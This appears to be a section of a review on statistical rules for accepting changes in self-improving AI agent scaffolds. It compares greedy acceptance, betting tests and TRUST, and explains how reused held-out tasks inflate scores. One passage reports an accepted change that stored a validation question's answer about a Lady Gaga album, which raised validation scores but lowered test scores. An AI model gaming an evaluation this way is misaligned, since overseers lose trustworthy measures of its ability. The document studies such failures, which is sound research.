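A benchmark can have too few tasks to detect a small gain. Detecting a 5-point gain takes roughly 630 shared tasks at the first attempt and nearly 1,400 at the tenth, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Running both agents on 630 tasks would also cost about $7,300 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's original price.

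Wu and colleagues first tried the method on a program that calculates 36 integrals and can change how finely it divides the interval. Accepting changes after eight test comparisons led to at least one wrong acceptance in 76.5% of 2,000 searches. Their method made no wrong acceptances and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used 8.9 times as many comparisons. A separate 5% test for each change did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons. With a stricter accuracy requirement, eight comparisons led to no wrong acceptances, so the extra confirmation did not help.

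They then simulated searches whose proposals mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. The table compares a 5% limit for each attempt with a 5% limit for the whole search. "Largest gain" is the size of the best improvements available, and the last three columns are averages per search.

| Largest gain | 5% limit applies to | Searches with a wrong acceptance | Improvements accepted | Improvements missed | Comparisons |
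|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | each attempt | 3.95% | 5.4 | 12.4 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | whole search | 0.15% | 5.0 | 12.7 | 7,135 |
| 0.10 | each attempt | 3.95% | 1.3 | 16.4 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | whole search | 0.15% | 0.3 | 17.4 | 6,737 |

When the largest gain was 0.10, searches using the stricter limit accepted fewer than 2% of the improvements. The stricter limit also prevented very little harm, because nearly all the wrong acceptances it avoided were of changes with no effect. With either limit, at most one search in 2,000 accepted a change that made things worse.

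The particular betting test was part of the problem, because its fixed stake of 20% suits larger gains. But even the best possible test, limited to 512 comparisons, would accept a gain of 0.10 at the tenth attempt less than 15% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also used the method while training an image classifier. The first change gained 11.9 points over 25,000 paired comparisons and passed. The next looked 0.4 points better in development but showed no gain in confirmation, so the system rejected it. This shows that the procedure works in practice, but separate 5% tests would have led to the same two decisions. The revised paper no longer counts some earlier results as confirmed, because the published error bounds did not support them.

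### Limiting the share of bad changes

TRUST, a method from Gao and colleagues, allows some wrong acceptances but guarantees that their expected share of all accepted changes is at most q, set at 30%. It counts an acceptance as wrong only if the true score falls by at least a tolerance ε, set at 10 points.

TRUST also uses a betting test, but its thresholds can fall as the search accepts more changes. By default, it sets each round's error level by dividing q equally over the planned rounds and multiplying the round's share by one plus the number of changes accepted so far. With q = 30% and 30 rounds, the first error level is 1%, which requires a wealth of 100. After one acceptance, the level rises to 2% and the required wealth falls to 50. After four, they are 5% and 20. A language model can raise or lower these levels before each test, depending on how promising the change looks.

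Gao and colleagues compared the rules on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two models and five searches per combination. Averaging the published results gives this table, in which any accepted change that did not improve the held-out score counts as wrong:

| Rule | Average gain | Wrong share of acceptances | Share of improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 50.6% |
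| Shawn's betting test | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| Whole-search limit, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| Whole-search limit, Bernstein test | 0 points | 0% | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 14.3% |

TRUST's lead over greedy acceptance is only about 1.3 standard errors, but it made far fewer wrong acceptances. It accepted only one improvement in seven and still achieved a similar gain, partly because the starting agent had deliberate faults. One version of it, for example, had instructions to answer every question with the first title in the text. When a few repairs provide most of the gain, a strict rule can miss many small improvements without losing much of the total.

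The comparison makes limits on the whole search look worse than they need to be, because a more sensitive test would have accepted more changes. The two rules with such limits had a generous total allowance of 50%, but only 40 tasks per decision. By Wu and colleagues' formula for the Hoeffding test, a candidate would need to lead by more than 32 points to pass in the first round and by about 47 points in the tenth.

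TRUST's results depend heavily on its settings. On one benchmark, it accepted no changes at a tolerance of zero, but at a tolerance of 15 points, 58% of its acceptances were wrong. Its formal guarantee is also weaker than the results in the table, since it allows nearly a third of accepted changes to reduce performance by 10 points or more.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that reusing tasks makes a bad candidate look better by no more than a fixed amount. The experiments use a limit of about 2 points. Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate the right limit from data.

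### Why held-out tasks wear out

An agent's score on held-out tasks is unbiased only if those tasks did not influence which agent the search chose. Each time the search uses the tasks to accept or reject a change, it favours agents that happen to do well on them. After many such decisions, the current agent's score on those tasks is no longer a fair estimate of its ability.

Repeated selection inflates scores even if the model proposing the changes never sees the tasks. In Hu and Tang's main study, the examples of failures came from a separate set, so the inflation came from repeated selection alone.

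Showing the proposer its failures on the same tasks makes the problem worse. Gao and colleagues tested this by using the same 20 questions to suggest and judge changes. The validation gain reached 24.4 points. On other questions, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after one round, and by the tenth round the agent was 2.2 points worse than at the start.

One accepted change stored the answer to a validation question about a Lady Gaga album, and the agent then answered that question correctly. But the system also retrieved the stored case for another question containing the word "album" and left out a paragraph that the agent needed as evidence. Scores fell on 13 of the 100 test questions and rose on none.

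As Wu and colleagues explain, drawing new random tasks from the same pool for each test keeps the test valid for average performance on that pool. It does not show that the agent has improved on tasks outside the pool, because the search may have adapted to the pool without improving the agent elsewhere.

### Strict rules or a final check?

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) takes the strict view that a scaffold should change "only when it can justify the change". It calls for held-out tests of existing abilities and a way to undo changes.

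Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, show that such a rule can eventually block all progress. Their basic rule accepts a change only if the gain on failed tasks is large enough to cover the biggest loss it allows on tasks the agent used to solve, plus measurement error. It can accept further changes only while the incumbent's average reward J satisfies

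J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε,

where Z is the failure rate, δ is the allowed change on previously solved tasks, and ε is the total measurement error. With δ at 5 points and ε at 4, an agent that solves more than about 91% of its tasks can never pass, however good the candidate. A rule that measures each candidate's actual losses can go further, but confirming smaller gains may take more and more tests.

The case for looser rules is that a search can learn from agents that are not yet better, such as the low-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. GEPA's results also suggest that many rough tests can find agents about as good as those found with fewer, more careful tests, as long as researchers don't rely on the search's own scores.

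The experiments found different amounts of harm from greedy acceptance, perhaps partly because they used tasks differently. Hu and Tang reused one fixed set of tasks, so lock-in made the greedy rule stricter. Gao and colleagues drew 40 tasks from a pool of 200 in every round, which should weaken lock-in and let more bad changes through. The agents and proposals also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

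Strict acceptance makes most sense for an agent already in use, because a harmful change affects its users at once. A search that runs separately from the working agent can tolerate mistakes along the way and save its unused tasks for the end. Suppose 300 tasks are unused and the two agents being compared disagree on one task in five. Splitting the tasks evenly over five decisions leaves 60 for each, so a gain must be about 11.5 points to equal two standard errors. Using all 300 for a single comparison of the starting and final agents lowers that threshold to about 5.2 points.
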